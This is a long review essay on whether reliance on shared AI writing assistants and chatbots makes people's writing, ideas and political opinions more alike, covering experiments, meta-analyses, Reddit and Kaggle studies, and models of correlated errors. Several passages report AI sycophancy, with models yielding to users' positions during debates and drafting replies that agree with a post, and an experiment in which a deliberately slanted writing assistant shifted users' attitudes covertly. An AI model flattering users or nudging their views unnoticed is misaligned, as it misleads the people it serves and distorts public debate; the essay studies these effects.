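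On the same essays, a simple classifier could tell Indian from American authors 90.6% of the time when people wrote alone and 83.5% when they had suggestions. For the emails, which don't mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

Some of the content changed too. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Three of the 36 Indians who had suggestions chose sushi as their favorite food, while none of the 24 without them did, though these numbers are too small to prove much. In the researchers' examples, people who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while people who had suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

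At the same time, the Indian participants' vocabulary became more varied within each essay and reached the American level. A text can therefore use a wider range of words while becoming more like everyone else's. The study's significance tests are less reliable than its effect sizes, because the tests treat thousands of essay pairs as independent evidence even though all the pairs come from 118 people.

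### How large is the average effect?

Most brainstorming experiments find that people's ideas become more alike when they use a language model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes one by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, in which people who used a language model each felt more productive but had more similar ideas as a group. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalyzed earlier studies of product ideas and found less diversity with GPT-3 or GPT-4 in every comparison, though the estimated effects ranged widely, from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations.

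*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis that combines the results of many studies, found that help from AI raised creativity by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86. The diversity estimate is uncertain because it comes from only six comparisons in four studies. Two of those comparisons come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and share a control group. Another study seems to compare stories by people with stories by models, rather than people with and without help. When Holzner and colleagues left out one extreme result, the estimated loss of diversity fell to 0.66.

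De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an average increase in similarity of 0.33 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random text written with AI would be closer to the rest of its group than one written without AI would be to its own group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With an effect of 0.86, the figure would be 73%.

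Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that AI made ideas most alike when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transportation, rather than a more open task, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. AI may therefore make ideas especially alike in civic debates, which usually concern specific problems, as when a council asks residents how to improve a tram plan.

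### When AI ideas add variety

Exposure to AI ideas can also make a group's ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire. Participants first saw example ideas. Depending on the condition, none, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, and the rest were answers from earlier participants in the same condition.

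With many AI examples, the group's ideas were more varied on average, and their variety grew faster during the experiment. A few AI examples had neither effect. Neither amount changed how creative individual ideas were, and labeling the examples as AI had no overall effect on variety or creativity.

These results most likely conflict with Doshi and Hauser's because the control groups differed. Doshi and Hauser's control group wrote without any examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw other people's ideas, which can also pull a person toward what has already come up. ChatGPT's ideas came from outside this chain of human ideas. An assistant that adds a few points about noise will widen the residents' debate if their letters are all replies to last week's letters about cost. The same assistant may narrow the debate if each resident would otherwise have written alone about a different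 concern.

Participants in this experiment also saw AI ideas in passing and were not told to build on them. People who ask an assistant to draft something probably take more from it. The answers were single ideas about objects, so the result may not extend to essays or arguments.

Most of the experiments that found convergence gave everyone the same model, and some also fixed the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues' participants couldn't change the instructions behind the suggestions, but what they typed still affected them. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o switched from Western to Indian suggestions once the text included some Indian context. Models have also produced a much wider range of arguments when researchers asked for essays that differed as much as possible. An experiment with one fixed prompt may therefore overstate convergence among people who explain what they want, though it may be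 realistic for those who accept whatever the model suggests.

Spreading people across several assistants should also help keep their writing and ideas varied. If forty residents split evenly among four assistants, only 23% of pairs of residents share an assistant. But models from different companies often make the same points, so the gain in variety would be smaller than that figure implies. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) proposes instead that one writer use two assistants with different roles. It suggests that this could expose writers to more possibilities than one general assistant would, but that extra assistants could also distract them.

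### After people stop using the tool

If people learn to think in an assistant's patterns, their work might remain similar even when they write alone. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 university students. All of them worked alone on day 1, about half used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and everyone worked alone again on days 7 and 30. The students listed uses for everyday objects and, except on day 30, proposed new features for products such as a virtual reality headset.

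| Average similarity between answers | Uses for objects: no ChatGPT | Uses for objects: ChatGPT group | Product features: no ChatGPT | Product features: ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Days 2 to 6, one group with ChatGPT | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Day 7, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Day 30, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.39 | – | – |

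Students had more novel and more useful ideas with ChatGPT, but their ideas were also more similar to each other. Both effects mostly disappeared when they lost access to it. When students came up with uses for objects, the gap in similarity between the groups fell from an average of 0.13 to 0.03 on day 7, and was 0.06 on day 30. Liu and colleagues conclude that homogeneity persists, but by these figures about a quarter to a half of it remained.

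Even that is uncertain. The object changed every day, so the larger gap on day 30 may be due more to that day's object, a sponge, than to memory. The researchers also plotted each group's ideas on a two-dimensional map. The two groups' ideas covered equal areas on day 7, but the former ChatGPT users' ideas covered a smaller area on day 30. If the significance tests treated each pair of ideas, rather than each student, as a separate observation, a few students with similar habits could have produced the difference.

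De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect in a small subset of their studies, which they call preliminary evidence. Padmakumar and He's results seem to count against a lasting effect, since the writers' own passages didn't become more alike. But the same people wrote with and without AI in that experiment, in random order, so any lasting effect of the suggestions could have carried over into the essays they wrote alone and made the conditions look more similar.

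### Longer texts look more alike

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many other things changed over that period, including how much people write. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how badly this can mislead. When the embeddings xᵢ of n texts all have length 1 and add up to s, the average similarity between the texts is

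H = (|s|² − n) / [n(n − 1)]

For a large collection of texts, the average similarity between pairs is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. Anything the texts share, whether an argument or just their size, makes the average embedding longer and so raises the similarity. Liu and Shu tested this on 20,000 long Reddit comments, using a popular encoder, a program that turns text into embeddings. The average similarity was 0.904 when they kept only the first ten words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150.

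Liu's earlier study reported that comments by conservatives on one political forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Their similarity rose by about 0.008, an eighth of the difference that length alone made in the test. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any period and either political side. This removed all the relevant content, but the random comments still reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals.

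Liu and Shu found the same problem on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After they controlled for length, none of their three encoders showed that technical sites had become more uniform following ChatGPT's release. Without that control, answers on two technical sites seemed to become much more alike, but they had also grown longer, from an average of 103 words to 109 on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. Random answers of the same lengths produced an increase in similarity at least as large.

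Researchers can also mistake the effect of news for the effect of AI. In weeks with major political events, comments from separate Reddit discussions became more alike, and the effect disappeared within six weeks. People were talking about the same event, though not necessarily making the same points about it. If the years after 2022 had more such weeks, similarity would have risen even without AI.

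Randomized experiments are less exposed to these problems because both groups write at the same time about similar things. Liu and Shu reanalyzed Doshi and Hauser's stories and found that those by writers with one AI idea were still more alike than those written without AI, with all three encoders. The effect was 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations when they compared each story with the average of the others, and 0.58 to 1.03 when they compared pairs, so the choice of calculation can roughly double the result for the same stories. The stories written with AI were also 10% to 17% longer. Controlling for length with the most vulnerable encoder reduced the effect to 0.21, which fell just short of statistical significance.

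One common correction reversed the result, making the stories written with AI look more varied than those people wrote alone. The correction subtracts the average embedding of all the stories from each story's embedding, then stretches the remainder back to length 1. The stories written with AI were closer to the average, so their remainders were smaller, and stretching them mostly amplified noise.

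### What has changed in published work

Other studies have found changes in real-world writing, which Liu and Shu's results don't rule out. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts from social media, news and science. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, they found that writing became more uniform and less complex, while its core content stayed the same. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of diversity in studies of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common.

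Computer code makes it easier to separate how people express a solution from the solution itself. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Many of these programs include a "seed", a number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers generally treat the choice as unimportant, and many pick 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

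Before ChatGPT's release, the share of seeded programs that used 42 as the seed was rising by 0.31 percentage points a month. Afterward it rose by about 1.23 points a month. The paper says the rate roughly tripled to 0.92 points, but in its regression table 0.92 is the increase in the rate, not the new rate. By May 2026 the share had reached 91.9%.

To see whether convergence went beyond such details, Burtch estimated the number of independent ways in which a contest's programs differed, using both the literal text of the code and embeddings meant to capture its approach. In the fitted trends, the number for the text fell from about 33 at ChatGPT's release to about 28 in spring 2026, while the number for the approach stayed near 25. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning method did not.

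The evidence that approaches didn't change is weaker than this contrast suggests. In contests where more of the code comments appeared to be AI-written, both the text and the approaches were more alike on average, although the link with approaches was about half as strong. The embeddings may also miss some differences between approaches.

Burtch attributes the pattern to what people leave the assistant to decide. A programmer who specifies the method but not the random seed gets the method they chose but the same seed as everyone else. By the same reasoning, a resident who asks for a letter about lost parking outside the shop leaves only the wording to the assistant. One who asks for "a letter against the tram" leaves the argument to it as well, and may send the council the same argument as the neighbors. Kaggle also rewards people for finding a better approach than their rivals, while residents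 writing to a council have much less reason to check whether someone else has already made their point.

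## Whether assistants move people toward the same beliefs

Residents who send the council the same argument may still disagree about the tram. For a few shared models to make people's beliefs more alike, four things would have to be true:

1. The models lean the same way on the questions people ask.
2. People change their minds in the direction of the answers.
3. The changes last, or people renew them by asking again.
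4. Enough people ask to affect the population as a whole.

Suppose residents rate the tram from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor), and reading an answer moves each of them a fraction *w* of the way toward the position in that answer. For any two residents,

new gap = (1 − w) × old gap + w × gap between the answers they read

Suppose the shopkeeper is at 2, the commuter is at 8, and *w* is 0.2. If both read an answer at 7, they move to 3 and 7.8. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, and average support rises from 5 to 5.4. If the shopkeeper's assistant gives an answer at 3 and the commuter's gives one at 7, the gap shrinks only to 5.6. If each assistant repeats its user's own view, neither person moves.

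### The Financial Times simulation

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots would bring opinions closer together, whereas social media had driven them apart. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes his comparison of chatbots to radio and television, which cost so much to run that elites and experts dominated them.

Burn-Murdoch supported this with a simulation, described in a critical article in UnHerd (2026). He had language models play users, gave half of them political opinions based on survey data, and let them discuss political subjects with the leading chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer. He classifies ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as center-left and Grok as center-right, but he expects chatbots in general to draw people away from the extremes.

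Burn-Murdoch's calculation is the formula above with *w* set to 0.2, so opinions will converge whenever the chatbots' answers differ less than the users' opinions do. The simulation can show what chatbots say to people with different politics, but it can't show that the answers persuade them, because Burn-Murdoch assumed that value of *w*.

UnHerd objects that this figure comes from an experiment with chatbots instructed to persuade people, and that the experiment doesn't support a 20% shift for everyone. An ordinary assistant probably has a smaller effect. The article also doubts that language models change their minds as people do, and it accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. The sycophancy charge is weaker if the simulated users revealed their opinions, because the chatbots' answers would then already include some agreement with them.

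### Why assistants might spread expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams had made a broader case for convergence a few weeks earlier. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his argument that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models are a "technocratising force" that shifts it back. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, Williams gives three reasons. Companies build assistants to be accurate and useful rather than to provoke a reaction. Assistants are polite, so a conversation with one is less of a performance than an argument on social media. They can also address one person's particular doubts, which no newspaper or broadcaster can do.

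According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American writer Walter Lippmann once proposed, which would gather facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens. But Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his extensive use of the models.

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the psychologist Eli Finkel and his colleague William Brady, who study polarization, expect commercial pressure to undo these advantages. They point out that ChatGPT began showing ads to free users in early 2026. OpenAI says the ads don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that a company paid for attention will gradually favor whatever keeps people talking, which is more likely to be flattery than correction. They offer no evidence that ads have changed any answers.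 They criticize the existing evidence more convincingly, noting that the chatbots that moved people toward the truth in experiments had been designed to challenge them.

### Do the models lean the same way?

On simple factual questions, assistants from rival companies often agree, even when their owners have different politics. Dylan Matthews, whose argument Williams built on, gives an example in *Pro-social media*. After an immigration officer shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company, whether she had been trying to run the officer over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews says that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

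The models also tend to lean the same way politically, though not equally far. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) measured how often four models from the Llama and Qwen families adopted the user's position during a five-turn debate. The rate rose from 48.2% in the first turn to 81.9% in the fifth with left-wing users, and from 8.8% to 18.6% with radical right users. The models yielded more to both groups over time, as sycophantic models do, but all four were more receptive to the left than to the right.

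Sycophancy makes the answers different users get less alike, while a lean shared across models makes them more alike. If models agreed equally with everyone, the shopkeeper and the commuter would each get their own view back. If the models agree more readily with the commuter, average support for the tram could rise without the two people's views getting much closer.

Developers also seem to have some choice about which way an assistant leans, since Grok differed from the other chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's classification. If people chose assistants to match their politics, the population could gather around two positions instead of one.

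### Six models and 65 proposals

Burn-Murdoch's simulation had no human participants. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) has since tested a similar question on 4,088 Americans, who rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The 65 proposals covered 12 topics, including taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbot design. Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

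The researchers compared the influence with deliberative polling to judge whether it was good. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses proposals in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organizers then measure how participants' opinions have changed. Four such polls between 2019 and 2023 had used the same 65 proposals.

The conversations averaged ten minutes, and about 44% of people said they had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political topics and 1.30 on the topics about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so they include people who gave a slightly different answer the second time by chance. The researchers also averaged the changes for each proposal, counting direction, so that these random changes would cancel out. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative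 polls also tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern.

The six models changed opinions in similar ways. The researchers tested for differences between the models on each of the 12 topics and found one only on targets for American emissions (*p* = 0.01). Twelve such tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in nine. But only about 43 people on average discussed a given topic with a given model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

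People's opinions did not become more alike, however. The standard deviation of their ratings rose by 0.11 points on the general political topics and 0.10 on those about chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans rose by a negligible 0.03 points after the conversations, but had shrunk by 0.31 in the polls.

The chatbots may not have caused the wider spread, since the difference from the travel group was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). But the results don't support the idea that people talking to similar models brings their opinions closer together. If every model raises every resident's support for the tram by half a point, the residents disagree as much as before. Similarly, X's algorithm moved opinions in one direction without making users from the two parties like each other more.

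Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, because a chatbot may challenge people less than a neighbor from the other party would. They did not test this. Conlon and Schwardmann did find that an ordinary assistant brought people's choices closer together, but their 30 tasks were mostly practical or personal decisions, and people may have been more willing to change their minds about those.

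The resemblance to deliberation is also better evidence of the direction of the influence than of its quality. A person could reach the same conclusion by weighing opposing arguments or by trusting a fluent answer. A chatbot with relevant information missing from the briefing material might rightly move opinion in the opposite direction from deliberation.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

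An assistant can also persuade people who asked it for help with wording, not for its opinion. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026).

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could accept them. These came from GPT-3.5, which researchers had instructed to favor testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without help.

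After writing, people who had seen the AI's suggestions were almost half a point closer to its position, on a 1-to-5 scale, than people who wrote alone. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. People who ignored the suggestions may already have differed from the others. But those who disliked testing were probably more likely to reject arguments for it, so the comparison seems more likely to understate the effect than to exaggerate it.

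The suggestions also had more influence than the list of arguments, so information alone can't explain the shift. Perhaps people inferred their opinions from what they had just written, or adjusted their opinions to match it. The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, and the first two apply less well to people who accepted none of the suggestions.

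The other experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others. People who saw suggestions again moved toward the AI's position, while those who didn't see any stayed where they were. Telling people about the slant, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

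These results show what a deliberately slanted assistant can do in one sitting. An ordinary assistant's slant is usually milder and may follow the writer's own opening sentence. If the accountant starts a letter with "I support the tram because", the assistant's suggestions will presumably support it too. Writers who haven't yet made up their minds are presumably easier to influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says he now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

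### Do the changes last?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1, which presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. They followed up with participants at least four weeks later.

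Conversations that broke with expectations reduced affective polarization, measured as the gap in warmth toward the two parties. Compared with the gap among people who talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, the gap was 5.3 points smaller among those whose chatbot was from the other party but agreed, and 3.1 points smaller among those whose chatbot was from their own party but disagreed. Both reductions had disappeared after a month. The only remaining effect was that people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw a larger distance between themselves and their party on the issue.

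People's own positions hadn't changed even on the day of the conversation, so the follow-up shows that warmer feelings fade but can't show how quickly a change of opinion would. Changes in some factual beliefs seem to last longer. Hewitt and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

Even a change that fades can matter if people keep using the assistant. Suppose each month's conversations move someone half a point toward the assistant's position, and half of the total shift fades before the next month's conversations. The shift would be 0.5 points after the first month's conversations, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and it would approach 1 point. The shift would stay smaller if the assistant ran out of new arguments, and it would fade if the person stopped using the assistant. No experiment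 has tracked people's political opinions over months of ordinary assistant use.

### How many people it would take

Even strong persuasion has little effect on a population if few people encounter it. About one person in ten uses a chatbot for news in a given week, according to the Reuters Institute's surveys. If one person in ten on each side of the tram debate moves a fifth of the way toward the same answer, the gap between the two sides' averages shrinks by 2%. If all of the 38% who use AI weekly for information moved that far, the gap would shrink by 7.6%. Both figures use Burn-Murdoch's generous value for *w*, and most requests for information have nothing to do with politics.

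A population's decisions can change long before its members all hold the same beliefs. Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania are enough to decide an American election. A small shift in one direction could change the result while leaving voters as divided as before.

### What happened on a political forum

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) found that assistants were moving people's political views further apart on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The study, first posted in January 2026, covers 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people.

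The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with speeches in Congress in 2021. Democrats more often said "gun violence", for example, and Republicans "illegal immigrants". They classified authors by the average score of their earlier comments, and then compared the months around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year before:

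effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

Subtracting the earlier year removes changes that happen every winter. Comments by liberal authors became 0.003 points more liberal, and those by conservative authors became about 0.003 points more conservative. These shifts are tiny on a two-point scale, but Wang and colleagues call them substantial because scores are so close together that 0.003 points would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostile and toxic language declined slightly on both sides.

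Nobody knows which of these comments AI helped to write, so the researchers inferred it from four signs: length, the number of passive verbs, a detection program's estimate that a person wrote the comment, and perplexity. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ p)

Here p is the probability that the model, GPT-2, gives to each word or word fragment in turn. Like the effective number, perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options. AI-written text tends to be more predictable and so to have lower perplexity.

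For some of the analysis, Wang and colleagues labeled comments "LLM-assisted" if they were in the 30% with the lowest estimated probability of being written by a human. These replies moved further toward the view in the post they answered, which made them more partisan when the two writers were on the same side and more moderate when they weren't. Because the effect was stronger between people on the same side, the forum as a whole became more divided. The researchers see this as a sign of sycophancy, where someone pastes a post into ChatGPT, asks for a reply, and gets one that agrees with the post.

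But the detector seems badly suited to the task. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three of the study's four three-month periods ended before ChatGPT existed. The study's cutoff also labels the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted, however many really are. Random errors do average out over millions of comments, as the researchers argue, but errors that depend on a comment's style or length don't.

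The main result is more reliable because it compares periods and doesn't need a detector. The researchers found no similar polarization when they tested false release dates for ChatGPT that were three weeks, six months or a year too early. The shift was also about four times as large among less active liberal authors as among active ones, and less active authors showed more signs of using AI. But they also wrote longer comments after the release, which might account for some of the shift, since a longer comment has more chances to include a partisan phrase.

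Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures what people express, not what they believe. Its data also end three months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used it than today.

### Less polarized or more alike?

When the gap between the shopkeeper and the commuter shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, between-user diversity falls. Someone worried about polarization will welcome that, but someone worried about homogenization will not. Burn-Murdoch and the critics of shared models are partly disagreeing about whether the same predicted change is good.

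Matthews gives a historical example in which both judgments were right. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three network newscasts. Viewers shared a picture of the world, but it was limited and relied heavily on official sources. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for editorializing in favor of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. Matthews notes that the same opinion would have been acceptable a few years later.

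Whether convergence is good depends largely on what people converge on. Suppose the four residents each believe a different figure for the tram's cost, and an assistant gives them all the audited figure. The entropy of their beliefs falls from 2 bits to zero, and only mistaken beliefs are lost. Now suppose each resident has a different top priority (shops, travel times, clean air or the budget), and the assistant leads them all to put the budget first. Entropy falls by the same amount, but no audit can show that the budget matters more than clean air, and three residents have stopped raising concerns that the council needed to hear.

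Williams's argument is strongest for factual questions. Experts know more than most people about what a tram will cost and how much pollution it will prevent, but they can't use that expertise to decide how much a shopkeeper's losses should count. A moderate position also isn't necessarily an expert one. The midpoint between two claims about the tram's cost may be a figure that no accountant would defend, and experts sometimes agree on a conclusion that most voters find extreme.

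Assistants don't persuade everyone equally, even on facts. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested conversations about common misconceptions in economics and found that models were less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased. If people see assistants as belonging to one party, the other party's supporters may learn less from them, and factual beliefs could stay divided. The study set each misconception against an "orthodox" economic statement, but the line between fact and doctrine isn't always clear. Some orthodox views later turn out to be wrong, a risk that Williams acknowledges.

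Most policy questions mix facts and values. One proposal in *DeliberationBench* was to eliminate greenhouse gas emissions from coal, ideally by 2035. Someone could come to support it after learning what replacing coal would cost, or after giving more weight to future generations. Their rating of the proposal could rise by the same amount in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask separately what people believe the policy will do and how much they care about each result.

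Some evidence suggests that chatbots could bring moderates' values closer together without shifting people with extreme views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a political stance. Moderates who were open to other arguments seemed the easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes held to them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed. These findings are exploratory and come from reading the conversations. If they hold up, residents with mild opinions about the tram would end up agreeing with the assistant, while its most committed supporters and opponents would remain as far apart as before.

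## What a society loses when many people rely on the same models

An epistemic monoculture is a condition in which many people form beliefs through the same source or method, so that their errors coincide. Critics of shared AI models borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if farmers plant a single variety. People in an epistemic monoculture can still disagree about what they want. For example, if an assistant leaves out the cost of moving water pipes whenever residents ask about a proposed tram line, supporters and opponents alike will underestimate the project's cost.

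### Better guesses, worse averages

Suppose 1,000 residents each estimate what the tram will cost, and the council takes the average. Their errors are random and would cancel out over many such questions. Let *s* be the variance of one resident's error and *c* the correlation between any two residents' errors. The variance of a sum of N errors has N terms equal to *s* and N(N − 1) terms equal to *cs*. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

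[Ns + N(N − 1)cs] / N² = s(1 + (N − 1)c) / N

In this example, errors are measured in units of $10 million, and residents working alone have a variance of 1, so a typical error is $10 million. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is 0.001, which is a typical error of about $320,000. If everyone instead asks the same assistant, and this reduces each resident's variance to 0.25 (a typical error of $5 million) but gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average rises to about 0.125. The council's average then has a typical error of $3.5 million, about eleven times larger than before, even though each resident's typical error has halved.

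This happens because half of the remaining variance comes from the assistant and is the same for everyone. Averaging cancels only the other half. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 residents are worth about two independent users of the assistant. Smaller groups have less to lose:

| Number of people averaged | Variance when working alone | Variance with a shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
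| 4 | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

Relying on the same assistant makes a group's judgment worse when the assistant is more accurate than one person but less accurate than the group's combined judgment. Such an assistant would help a family or a small committee but make an electorate less accurate. If the error its users shared were smaller than the crowd's, perhaps because the assistant had found an audited figure, it would help even the electorate.

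Errors in real crowds were never independent, though, because residents who grew up with the same textbooks and watch the same newscast already share some of them. If the correlation between their errors was above about 0.12 before anyone used an assistant, the variance of their average was already above 0.125, and the assistant would improve the average as well. Peter and colleagues point out that mass media also influenced which subjects the public thought about, until search engines, recommendation feeds and users' own posts spread that influence more widely. They argue that reliance on a few models would concentrate it again.

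Shared facts also have a value that the formula leaves out. If residents each have a different cost estimate, they may never get as far as arguing about whether the tram is worth the money. A widely read source also has more people to find its mistakes, and one correction reaches all of them. But this works best when readers can inspect the same text, as they can with a textbook. An assistant writes each resident a new answer in private, so a thousand answers could omit the water pipes without anybody noticing the pattern.

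### When a more accurate tool leads to worse choices

A shared tool can also do harm when no averaging is involved. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

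If both firms use the algorithm, whichever chooses later has to accept the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it could often have hired the first choice from a fresh list. Let π and σ be two independent and equally accurate rankings, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the first two candidates in π. Independence helps the later firm if

average of (π₁ − π₂), when π and σ have different first choices, > 0

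One condition is that when two rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. Kleinberg and Raghavan add the condition that the later firm does better when the earlier one used a less accurate ranking, since this leaves better candidates behind. If both conditions hold, then at some levels of accuracy each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it. The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

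The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's ordinary examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing an algorithm has no effect, and a case with 15 candidates in which firms do better by sharing one. They can construct much worse cases, including ones where the total value changes from positive to negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

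The model applies to information only when one person's choice uses up an option. Two reporters who each want a tram story that nobody else has are competing like the firms in the model. If both ask the same assistant what to investigate, the slower one is left with the assistant's second suggestion, and both may miss stories that aren't on its list. Residents who only want to know the fare aren't competing, because any number of people can use the same fact.

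### Do different systems fail together?

A second assistant can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't share them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how far the failures of different systems coincide:

homogenization = share of cases in which every system fails / product of the systems' separate failure rates

A value of 1 means the failures coincide as often as they would by chance. Suppose two assistants each get 10% of the residents' questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. If both are wrong on 5%, the ratio is 5. The second assistant is then wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, so a second opinion catches 50% of the first assistant's errors instead of 90%.

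Bommasani and colleagues expected that systems built from shared parts would fail together more often. They first trained simple programs to predict things such as credit risk, employment and health insurance from personal records. The programs for different tasks learned either from records of the same people or from records of different people drawn at random from the same dataset. Failures generally coincided more when the programs learned from the same people, though in some tests the difference vanished or reversed. Average error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so testing each program's accuracy separately would not have revealed the difference in shared failures.

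Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. In tasks using photographs of faces, failures coincided most among systems trained from scratch, without the shared model, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In text tasks, failures coincided most when developers left the shared model's parameters unchanged and added only a simple classifier on top.

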